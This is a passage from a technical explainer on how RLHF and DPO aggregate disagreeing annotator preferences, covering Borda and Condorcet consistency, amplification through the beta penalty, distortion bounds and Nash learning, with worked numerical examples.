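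| Response | Votes against full answer | Votes against cautious answer | Votes against refusal | Total votes | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Cautious answer | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

The cautious answer wins with 7 votes, against 6 for the full answer and 2 for the refusal, although three of the five annotators prefer the full answer to both alternatives. The best-fitting scores put the cautious answer 0.31 above the full answer and 1.55 above the refusal. These scores imply that 58% of annotators would choose the cautious answer over the full one, but only 40% do.

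The full answer is a majority winner, or Condorcet winner, because it beats each alternative in a head-to-head vote. In social choice theory, a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always ranks such a response first. A stricter test, pairwise majority consistency, requires the ranking to match the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent order. The Borda rule fails both tests here. One early counterexample to majority consistency in reward learning depended on comparing some pairs more often than others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that the failure persists when every pair is compared equally often, as in this example.

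Whether this outcome is a flaw is debatable. The full answer is the last choice of 40% of the annotators, while the cautious answer is nobody's last choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. Someone who wants an assistant that few people object to may prefer Borda to majority rule. The classic criticism is that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

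Under Borda, a response wins if a large enough majority ranks it first. Suppose a share s of annotators rank one response first among n equally common candidates. That response gets at least s(n − 1) votes per annotator, and a rival gets at most (1 − s) + (n − 2). The first number is larger when s exceeds (n − 1)/n. A response is therefore guaranteed to win if more than two thirds of annotators rank it first among three candidates, or more than 90% among ten. A smaller majority often wins too, depending on how everyone ranks the remaining responses.

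In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested this five-annotator profile with three colours in place of the answers. They generated 2,048 comparisons, fitted a reward model and used that reward model to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to name its favourite colour. The trained model almost always named the Borda winner. When they removed the third colour and repeated the experiment, the model almost always named the majority's choice. This is direct evidence that the theory predicts what a language model learns to output, though only for one-word answers and artificial annotators.

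Sometimes no option beats every other by majority. If a third of annotators rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and the rest C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can fit this cycle, because score differences around a loop must add up to zero. Matching each majority would take a gap of log 2, and the three gaps would add up to 3 log 2, as Dong, Yu and Poupart calculate. All three Borda scores are equal, so the fitted model predicts an even split on each pair. In a run by Maura-Rivero and colleagues with such preferences among colours, the trained model settled on one colour, apparently by chance.

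According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a majority winner always exists when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A winner can also exist when there is a cycle, if one response beats every alternative and the cycle is only among those alternatives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda voting also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three majority annotators falsely rank the cautious answer below the refusal, their first choice, the full answer, wins with 6 points, against 5 for the refusal and 4 for the cautious answer. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider this less of a worry for language models, because there are so many possible responses and training produces scores rather than a single winner. An annotator would also need some idea of how others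 were voting.

### Unanimous pairs

The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum at finite scores, and agreement can prevent that. If there are only two responses and all annotators prefer the same one, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty of (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores, with λ above zero, so that the loss always has exactly one minimum. When all candidates are equally common, as they assume, the penalty preserves the ranking by Borda score because it only adds a multiple of r(y) to the increasing function f in the proof.

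The five-annotator example needs no such penalty, even though everyone prefers the cautious answer to the refusal. Two annotators prefer the refusal to the full answer, and three prefer the full answer to the cautious one. If the cautious answer's lead over the refusal grew without limit, the scores would fit some of those votes ever worse. In general, the scores grow without limit only when the responses divide into two groups and every label comparing a response from one group with a response from the other favours the same group.

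### The candidates affect the result

A Borda score is an average over candidates, so changing which responses annotators see can change the ranking of two responses they have already compared. In the five-annotator example, the cautious answer beats a refusal 5–0, while the full answer beats it only 3–2, so each refusal among the candidates favours the cautious answer. Every other candidate slightly favours the full answer. The full answer scores higher when refusals make up less than 20% of the candidates, and the cautious answer scores higher when they make up more, whatever the mix of the remaining candidates.

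So a developer could change the ranking of the two answers without changing any annotators, just by generating the candidates with a model that refuses more often. Merging datasets can also change the ranking, because each source brings its own candidates as well as its own annotators.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with an even smaller change. Two equally common types of annotator assign these rewards:

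| Annotator type | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Each annotator chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with these rewards, and the first two responses are equally common among the candidates. DPO ranks the second response above the first when the third makes up 2% of the candidates, but ranks the first above the second when the third makes up 4%. The order flips at about 3.7%. The second response narrowly wins the direct comparison, 50.2% to 49.8%, but the first beats the third response 57.5% of the time, while the second beats it only 52.0% of the time. More data would not help, since these figures assume unlimited labels. The average rewards are 4.5 for the first response and 5 for the second, and they don't depend on the candidates.

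The result also depends on how reliably annotators pick the response they value more. This reliability is represented by their choice sharpness, κ, which multiplies the reward difference inside the logistic function. With all three candidates equally common and κ at 1, DPO ranks the first response above the second. If κ is halved and everyone's values stay the same, DPO ranks the second above the first.

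These flips happen only when the scores are close, and Shirali and colleagues designed their artificial example that way. They also found a flip in survey data. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then treated the four options as candidate responses. When the candidates were equally common, option C had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Shifting a fifth of the candidate distribution put a different option on top. That shift is bigger than in the artificial example, and survey answers are not chatbot responses, but the result shows that real disagreement can be close enough for the mix of candidates to change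 which one scores highest.

Some comparisons may be missing from the data. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a three-way cycle to illustrate how the learned reward depends on which comparisons a dataset contains. If the data compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A, the fit puts A first and C last, even though a majority prefers C to A. The Borda theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that any two candidates can be compared.

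### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Borda scores are sensitive to the number of these variants in a dataset, and that number depends more on how developers sampled the responses than on what people want.

Adding copies of an answer can make it lose. In the five-annotator example, the cautious answer wins when there is one candidate of each kind. Adding three paraphrases of it, which annotators can't tell apart from the original in quality, reduces the refusal to one candidate in six, or 17%. That is below the 20% threshold, so the full answer wins. Adding three paraphrases of the full answer instead would also make the full answer win.

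Halpern and colleagues discuss a formal test for this problem that Procaccia and co-authors proposed. A method is robust to approximate clones if, when a near-copy of a response is added, the copy gets almost the same score as the original and the scores of existing responses barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry learning fails this test. Procaccia and co-authors propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, then weighting each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. Near-copies share a region of that space, so they split its weight. With a small penalty on the scores, the weighted method passes the test if preferences change smoothly between similar responses.

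The weights still depend on how the developer measures similarity. A polite refusal and a blunt one might count as very different if the measure compares wording, but as copies if it compares meaning. Removing exact duplicates is much easier but leaves paraphrases in place.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This cleaning step also changes the voting rule.

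The change follows from the Borda theorem. After the majority vote, the share P(y ≻ z) is 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. A response's Borda score is then the share of candidates it beats in a majority contest. Ranking responses by number of wins is called the Copeland rule. In the five-annotator example, the full answer wins two contests, the cautious answer one and the refusal none, so the full answer now comes first.

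In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that when every annotator ranks all the responses, this modified training always puts a majority winner first. It also never reverses a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments take such a majority vote and treat the size of the majority as noise.

Keeping only the majority choice for each pair makes a 51–49 split count as much as a unanimous one. In the earlier merger, refusal won once dataset A supplied a third of the labels. If large panels had labelled each pair and the developer had taken the majority choice, nearly all of A's labels would favour refusal and nearly all of B's would favour answering, so A would have to supply half of the labels for refusal to win. With panels of three, about 97% of A's majority labels and 22% of B's would favour refusal, and the threshold would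 be 38%. The winner can therefore depend on how many annotators label each pair and whether the developer takes a majority vote first, even if the annotators' opinions stay the same.

A majority vote also requires several labels on the same pair, so it can't resolve a conflict between datasets that label different pairs, as merged datasets usually do.

### When each pair has one annotator

Xiao and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend ordinary RLHF. They argue that it works well in practice, even though it can violate the basic principles of majority voting, because labels are expensive and developers usually pay for only one per pair. Every P(y ≻ z) in the data is then 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rules coincide. They prove that reward learning satisfies both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency if exactly one annotator labels each possible pair of responses.

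The theorem is correct, but the "majority" in it is a single label. It guarantees that the reward model ranks first any response that won all its comparisons in the dataset, which need not be the response that most annotators prefer. (A response that never loses has no finite best score, so the theorem also needs a penalty like the one for unanimous pairs.)

In the five-annotator example, suppose each of the three pairs goes to one annotator, chosen at random and independently for each pair. The cautious answer always beats the refusal. The full answer, which is the population's majority winner, beats each of the other two with probability 0.6, so it wins both contests and comes first only 36% of the time. The cautious answer comes first slightly more often, 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get equal scores. If one randomly chosen annotator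 labels all three pairs instead, the full answer comes first 60% of the time, because the dataset copies that person's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Even with one label per pair, reward learning can fail to respect a unanimous preference. In a three-way cycle, all three responses get the same score, even though every label on any given pair favours the same response. Some datasets also have more than one label per pair, such as MultiPref, which has four human labels for each. Many public datasets contain only two responses per prompt, so with one label per pair, majority consistency within a prompt just means following that label.

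Their evidence on practice comes from OpenAI, whose labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which supplies every pair the theorem needs. But if one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, that ranking contains no disagreement for a voting rule to resolve. The disagreement is between rankings that different people made for different prompts.

Dai and Fleisig argue that elections are an imperfect model for preference training. Voters all choose among the same few candidates, whereas each annotator sees a small part of an unlimited set of prompts and responses, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has compared. They conclude that the requirement to elect any response that most people rank first has no clear equivalent in preference training. Their version of Condorcet consistency compares the average strength of people's preferences and requires a minimum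 margin, so a strongly felt minority view can outweigh a weak majority.

Generalisation also undermines the defence of RLHF. A dataset might contain a thousand similar questions about risky hobbies, each with a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal, where one randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. Each question's labels are all 0 or 1, as the theorem of Xiao and colleagues requires. But across the thousand questions, about 600 labels favour the full answer over the cautious one, about 600 favour it over the refusal, and all 1,000 favour the cautious answer over the refusal. A reward model that learns one score for each kind of answer fits the same proportions as in the original five-person vote, so it ranks the cautious answer first.

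## How training turns a narrow majority into a near-uniform answer

The Borda theorem identifies which response scores highest, but how often a trained model gives each response also depends on the penalty weight β and on how likely the reference model already was to give it. At the values of β that developers usually choose, a score gap that reflects a 60–40 split among annotators can make the model give the higher-scoring response almost every time.

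### From a score gap to a share of answers

RLHF and DPO both aim at the ideal policy given earlier:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

To prove that no policy does better, put the DPO derivation's expression for the reward into the RLHF objective. For any policy π, that gives

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π\*, so that is where the objective is highest.

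Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

When there are two responses and a share p of the labels favors one of them, the best-fitting score gap is the log-odds of p, so exp(gap/β) equals (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 0.1, training raises the odds among the labels to the tenth power.

In the earlier merger, 90% of dataset A's labels and 30% of dataset B's favoured refusing a borderline request. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to refuse or answer.

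| A's share of the labels | Labels favouring refusal | Refusals at β = 1 | Refusals at β = 0.1 | Refusals at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 40% | 54% | 54% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 35% | 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 30% | 48% | 48% | 31% | 0.03% |
| 25% | 45% | 45% | 12% | under 0.01% |

With equal numbers of labels from each dataset, the odds of refusal at β = 0.1 are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A modest change in the data mixture can reverse this behaviour. If dataset A's share of the labels falls to 30%, the model answers more than two thirds of the time. Near an even split between labels that favour refusing and labels that favour answering, each percentage point moves the refusal rate by about 1/β points, or ten points at β = 0.1.

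Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same power law and report that β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1. In their example, when preferences split 80–20 and β = 0.1, the model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time.

Training amplifies quirks of the voting rule in the same way. Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large once a language model is trained on it. In the five-annotator example, the cautious answer scored only 0.31 above the full answer, which three of the five preferred. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the trained model gives the cautious answer about 96% of the time and the full answer about 4%.

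Developers sometimes want training to sharpen the majority's view. If the dissenting 40% clicked the wrong button, following the other 60% almost every time corrects the error. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, where they put disagreement between raters at 37% and note that much of it may be noise. But the same exponent applies to real disagreement. It also applies to choices where variety is harmless, so if annotators slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal policy uses that word nearly every time.

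Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the collapse, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula partly supports the second account, because as β approaches zero, the model gives the top-scoring response every time, even if only 51% of annotators prefer it. Slocum and colleagues object that β controls both how strongly the penalty encourages varied output and how strongly it discourages output that is unlikely under the reference model. A developer who raises β to preserve a minority's answer therefore also keeps the model closer to the reference model's behaviour.

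### What the reference model preserves

For two responses, the formula can be written as a sum:

log-odds of the trained model = log-odds of the reference model + (1/β) · log-odds of the labels

The trained model reproduces the label shares for every possible split only if β is 1 and the reference model assigns both responses the same probability. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that no real reference model is uniform over all responses. A uniform model would produce mostly gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless.

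Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which training virtually disregards a minority's preferences. In their main analysis, the cause is a lopsided reference model, and collapse can occur even when the labels are closely split. Suppose β is 1, the reference model favours answering over refusing by 99 to 1, and 60% of labels favour refusal. The trained model then refuses only 1.5% of the time, so in this case training virtually disregards the majority's preference. The researchers treat a small β as a separate source of bias, and calculate that at β = 0.1 any label share above 70% becomes an output share above 99%.

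At more typical values of β, the reference model matters most when the vote is close. At β = 0.1, a 60% majority for refusal multiplies the odds of refusal by 58. If the reference model answers 999 times in 1,000, the trained model still answers about 95% of the time, because the minority's preferred behaviour was already so common. An 80% majority multiplies the odds by about a million, so a model trained from the same reference refuses 99.9% of the time.

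Xiao, Li and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities to see how lopsided reference models are. One response was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a model writes one at a time) and so shrinks as the text gets longer. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it looks, because a model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, and users are affected by the total probability of all of them, which a comparison of two individual texts doesn't measure.

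Their correction, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. It maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), and the solution makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r). For two responses, these probabilities match the label shares. Used alone, the bonus also encouraged meaningless text. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose above 2,300 for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao, Li and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only where the reference model's probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere.

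They tested this version on HH-RLHF by measuring the divergence between the language model's relative preference for two responses and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. Divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. The test divides rewards by β before comparing, so at β = 0.1 a response favored by 60% of labels has a target preference of 98%. Even a perfect match for OPT would therefore not restore the annotators' shares. The Llama result avoids that problem, but the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

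### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes that the reward model has learned the exact log-odds of the labels and that training reaches the optimum, but neither is true in practice. Reward models often overfit, and Xiao, Li and colleagues suggest that β may then partly rescale an inaccurate reward, which would reduce its distorting effect. Developers also stop training early, which reduces the bias by leaving the model closer to the reference model but doesn't change the target it is moving towards.

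When the labels for a pair are unanimous, no finite gap minimises the DPO loss, just as in reward learning, so β no longer sets a limit. At β = 0.1, even a thousandfold increase in the preferred response's relative odds corresponds to a predicted preference of only 67%, so training keeps raising the odds. How far they rise depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and what the network can represent.

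Most pairs in pooled data have a single label, so each one looks unanimous. Disagreement restrains DPO only if the network treats similar pairs from different sources alike, so that their opposing labels offset each other. A network that memorises the pairs can fit both sets of labels on the training prompts, and its behaviour on new prompts is then hard to predict from the share of labels on each side. The DPO loss also controls only how likely one response is relative to the other, which is how training on pairs of refusals could make models refuse less.

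Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that Azar and co-authors proposed, has a bounded objective. It uses the Borda score itself, as Shirali and colleagues note, where DPO uses a fitted Bradley–Terry score. A Borda score can't leave the range from 0 to 1, so the reward gap can't grow without limit. With two equally common candidates, and a response's comparison with itself counted as a tie, the gap is p − ½ and the ideal odds are

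π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (p − ½) / β )

With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, a model trained on a 60% majority produces the majority's preferred response 73% of the time under IPO and 98% under DPO. When the labels are unanimous, IPO's target odds are about 148 to 1, while DPO has no finite target. Developers tune β separately for each method, so these figures don't show that IPO models are milder in practice. IPO also keeps the Borda ordering, so it changes how strongly training favours the winning response but not which response wins.

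### Opinion mixtures with known proportions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested amplification by controlling the mix of opinions in the training data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, divided by party, education or religion, most often gave different answers. For each division they built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate given answers. Some then went through DPO with β = 0.1, a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or both.

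Their agreement score is the share of questions on which a model sides with the first group, out of those on which it sides with either. On rephrased versions of questions in the training data, the models favored the larger group by more than its share of the data. Averaged over the uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%, the excess was between 11.5 and 14.2 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and division, and 5.5 in the other. Always siding with the larger group would give an excess of 25 points, and the ideal formula at β = 0.1 gives almost that, so the amplification was about half of what the theory allows. Scoring only a model's top answer could exaggerate the effect, but it persisted when Liu and colleagues used the full distribution of answers.

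On questions the training data did not cover, the models still shifted towards the larger group, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

Two results don't fit the formula. Supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no preference pairs, amplified imbalances about as strongly as the sequences ending in DPO. The sequences ending in GRPO amplified them least, although Liu and colleagues ran GRPO with no KL penalty, which in theory should produce complete collapse. They suggest this is because GRPO learns from differences in reward among the model's own sampled answers, so once most samples agree, little signal remains and learning slows. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification.

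The reference model influenced the result, as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues prepared eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each on new mixtures. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, because balanced labels create no reward gap. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to bring an extreme version back to the middle, while a second round of supervised fine-tuning did so with a mixture between 40% and 60%.

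### Narrower answers in general

Other experiments measure how varied a model's answers are, but not whose preferences those answers still reflect. For example, when Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it kept reusing the same name for the doctor.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7B versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The figures below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

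| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because supervised fine-tuning on the output of two teacher models had already left Think with little. By contrast, a different paper also titled *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn et al., 2025) found that DPO narrowed two earlier OLMo models much more than supervised fine-tuning did. Which stage narrows a model most seems to depend on the data as well as the method.

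Think lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM's prompts about values, but its answers still tended to contradict one another, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect a range of views or incoherence. Some of the preference pairs for Instruct came from a GPT judge, so Instruct's loss of diversity under DPO doesn't directly measure what happens to views held by a minority of people.

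Methods also differ in how much they reduce the diversity of a model's answers, even when the starting model is the same. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm. It stayed at 0.41 after KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. Logical diversity, which reflects whether answers contradict each other, barely changed under PPO (1.08 to 1.07) and fell to 0.95 under DPO. When the models also had supervised fine-tuning on the news task, semantic diversity was 0.30 or 0.31 for every method.

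Models wrote much of the text in preference data, which could make answers more uniform. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, ruled this out by using only human-written responses from Reddit and StackExchange, with human votes. They trained Qwen and Llama models on the same responses, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to the popular ones. The stronger the weighting, the lower the probability the trained models assigned to unseen human responses. The same happened when the weighting favoured unpopular responses or was random.

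Under the formula, if the reference model already matches the range of things people write, any reward that differs between responses moves the trained model away from that range, whichever responses the reward favours. DPO had this effect on a model fitted to the human responses, which then predicted people's preferences better but their writing worse. Training directly on human responses reversed more of this loss than prompting the model with a persona or using DPO to favour human answers over the model's own.

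## What the hidden vote costs users on average

Training can turn a narrow lead into a near-uniform answer, so it matters whether the leading response serves users best. A natural test is average utility, meaning how much users value a response on average. Even unlimited pooled comparisons can't identify the response with the highest average utility, because they record which response each annotator preferred but not by how much.

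### A mild majority against a large need

The college-admissions chatbot that learned to leave out Pell Grants shows the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of its customers might have high incomes. They don't quantify how much each group cares, so the utilities below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Low-income students (20%) | High-income students (80%) | Average |
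|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Leaves it out | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

If all students pick the answer they value more, 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out. At β = 0.1, a model trained on those labels will almost never mention the grant. Yet mentioning it every time would give users 30% more utility on average.

If the information is instead worth only 0.3 to low-income students, they still prefer to see it, so the labels stay the same. But the average for mentioning the grant falls to 0.38, and leaving it out becomes the better policy. A method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if a procedure deterministically turns unlimited comparisons with hidden context into a utility function, then for some population that function ranks responses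 differently from average utility.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that reward learning can depart from average utility even when most annotators prefer the higher-average response in every pair. This can happen with the five annotators who compared a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. Suppose the three who prefer the full answer value the responses at 1, 0.3 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages are 0.60, 0.38 and 0.16, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair, but the cautious answer still gets the highest reward.

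Each person's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. The learned ranking matches average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution. The theorem also requires the difference between two deviations to be close to zero often enough. Ordinary labelling error plausibly produces deviations like this. Income does not, because it raises a student's utility for one answer and lowers it for the other, by different amounts for different students.

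Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the gap through percentiles. Each person adds to a response's Borda score the share of candidates they value less than that response. A student who desperately needs the grant information therefore adds no more to its score than someone who finds it marginally the best answer, because each can do no more than rank it first.

Inconsistent choices reveal some of the missing information. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model with choice sharpness κ, so their choices are less reliable when little is at stake. High-income students, who barely care, often pick the answer that mentions the grant, while low-income students rarely pick the one that omits it. With the utilities in the table, the answer that mentions the grant wins the vote only when κ is below about 5.

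Halpern and colleagues explain that the average utility gap can't be recovered from the vote, even with only two responses, unless choice probabilities rise linearly with utility differences. The logistic curve doesn't meet this condition because it flattens out at large differences. A 50–50 split may therefore come from a population that doesn't care, or from a small group with a lot at stake opposing a large group with little at stake.

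Asking each annotator more than one question helps. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal the whole mix of annotator types. A developer could then use that mix to calculate average utility or any other measure of welfare. Merged datasets that drop annotator identities can't be used this way because nobody can tell which labels came from the same person.

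### How much any method must lose

Maximising average utility exactly is impossible, but a method might still come close. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how close with a quantity from voting theory called distortion. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model with the same κ, and that data are unlimited. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A value of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

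In the older literature, where voters always pick what they value more, the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Bradley–Terry noise makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

once there are many possible responses. For large κ this is about κ/2.

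Their proof builds a population whose labels contain no information. Suppose κ is 4.6, so that an annotator picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. About 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every response, including the special one, then wins exactly half its comparisons, so a method can only guess which one is special. With enough responses, it will nearly always guess wrong. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, about 2.3 times the 0.08 of the others. This ratio approaches the formula's value of 2.34 as the value the majority places on the other responses shrinks.

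The formula measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. When one person gains 1 unit of utility from a response, its expected vote rises 0.49 above an even split. When ten people gain 0.1 units each, the total utility is the same, but the expected vote rises by 1.13 in total, more than twice as much.

So, oddly, more reliable annotators weaken the guarantee. The unavoidable factor is 1.08 at κ = 1 and 5 at κ = 10. As κ grows, annotators' choices come to indicate perfectly which option they prefer, but stop indicating how strongly they prefer it.

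### Nash learning as a two-player game

Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Munos and co-authors, achieves this limit. It uses no reward scores and trains directly on the shares of people who prefer one response to another. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a policy, meaning a probability for every response. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. The method looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent. Because the game treats both players alike and one player's gain is the other's loss, such a policy at least breaks even against any other policy.

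With a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Fishburn later developed. It puts all the probability on the majority winner if there is one, and divides it among several responses if there is none because majorities form a cycle.

Suppose ten annotators rank three responses. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and three rank them C, A, B.

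| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | RLHF output at β = 0.1 | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 30% | – | 5% | 40% |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a three-way cycle like this, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Those margins are 40 points (B over C), 20 points (C over A) and 40 points (A over B), which gives the lottery in the last column. Against an opponent who always plays A, the lottery plays B a fifth of the time and loses by 40 points, and plays C two fifths of the time and wins by 20. These results cancel out, as they do against an opponent who always plays B or always plays C.

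If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the model trained with RLHF mostly produces A, which has the highest Borda score. It almost never produces C, although six of the ten annotators prefer C to A.

Nash learning reaches the optimal distortion because its policy must at least tie in votes with every opponent, including the policy that maximises average utility. This guarantees that its average utility falls short of the maximum by at most the factor in the formula. The proof also holds when the model can move only a limited distance from the reference model, as long as both players have the same limit.

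In the student-aid case, with two answers and annotators who always pick the one they value more, the majority's answer wins under Nash learning just as it does under RLHF. In the five-annotator example, the full answer is a majority winner, so an unpenalised Nash policy gives it every time, even to the two people who ranked it last. The guarantee limits how bad the average can get, but it doesn't ensure that the method picks the better response in any given case.

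In practice, nobody can solve the game exactly over all possible texts, so developers approximate it by training a model against earlier versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues add that near-duplicate texts can distort a maximal lottery, however similar they are, although exact duplicates don't.

### What RLHF and DPO can lose

Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, which is twice the figure for Nash learning. They also prove that it is at most the square of the Nash factor. For annotators with the 1% error rate, RLHF's distortion is at most 5.5, compared with 2.34 for Nash learning. The same bounds hold for DPO.

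The square appears because RLHF compares both its winner and the best response with the average candidate, rather than with each other, so the curve of the logistic function can distort both comparisons.

| Method | No limit on leaving the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About κ/2 | About κ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about κ and a multiple of κ² | Can grow exponentially in κ, or without bound |

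The last cell is the alarming one. Here is a version of the construction behind it, with κ = 10 and three responses.

| Response | Value to 3 users in 10,000 | Value to everyone else | Average | Frequency among candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 1 in 22,000 |
| C | 0 | 1 | nearly 1 | Nearly all |

About 73% of annotators would choose A over B, but the data hardly ever include that comparison. A and B are almost always compared with C, which almost always wins, so their rewards depend on the rare cases where annotators choose them over C. Annotators choose B over C about 3.5 times in 10,000 and A over C about 2.7 times in 10,000, so B gets the higher reward.

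That would be harmless if the trained model could produce C. But suppose the reference model splits its answers between A and B and almost never writes C. The limit on how far the trained model can move from the reference model then puts C out of reach, and RLHF trains the model to produce B rather than A. Users get an average of 0.0003 when they could have had 0.1. This is a loss of more than 300-fold, and the factor grows roughly exponentially with κ.

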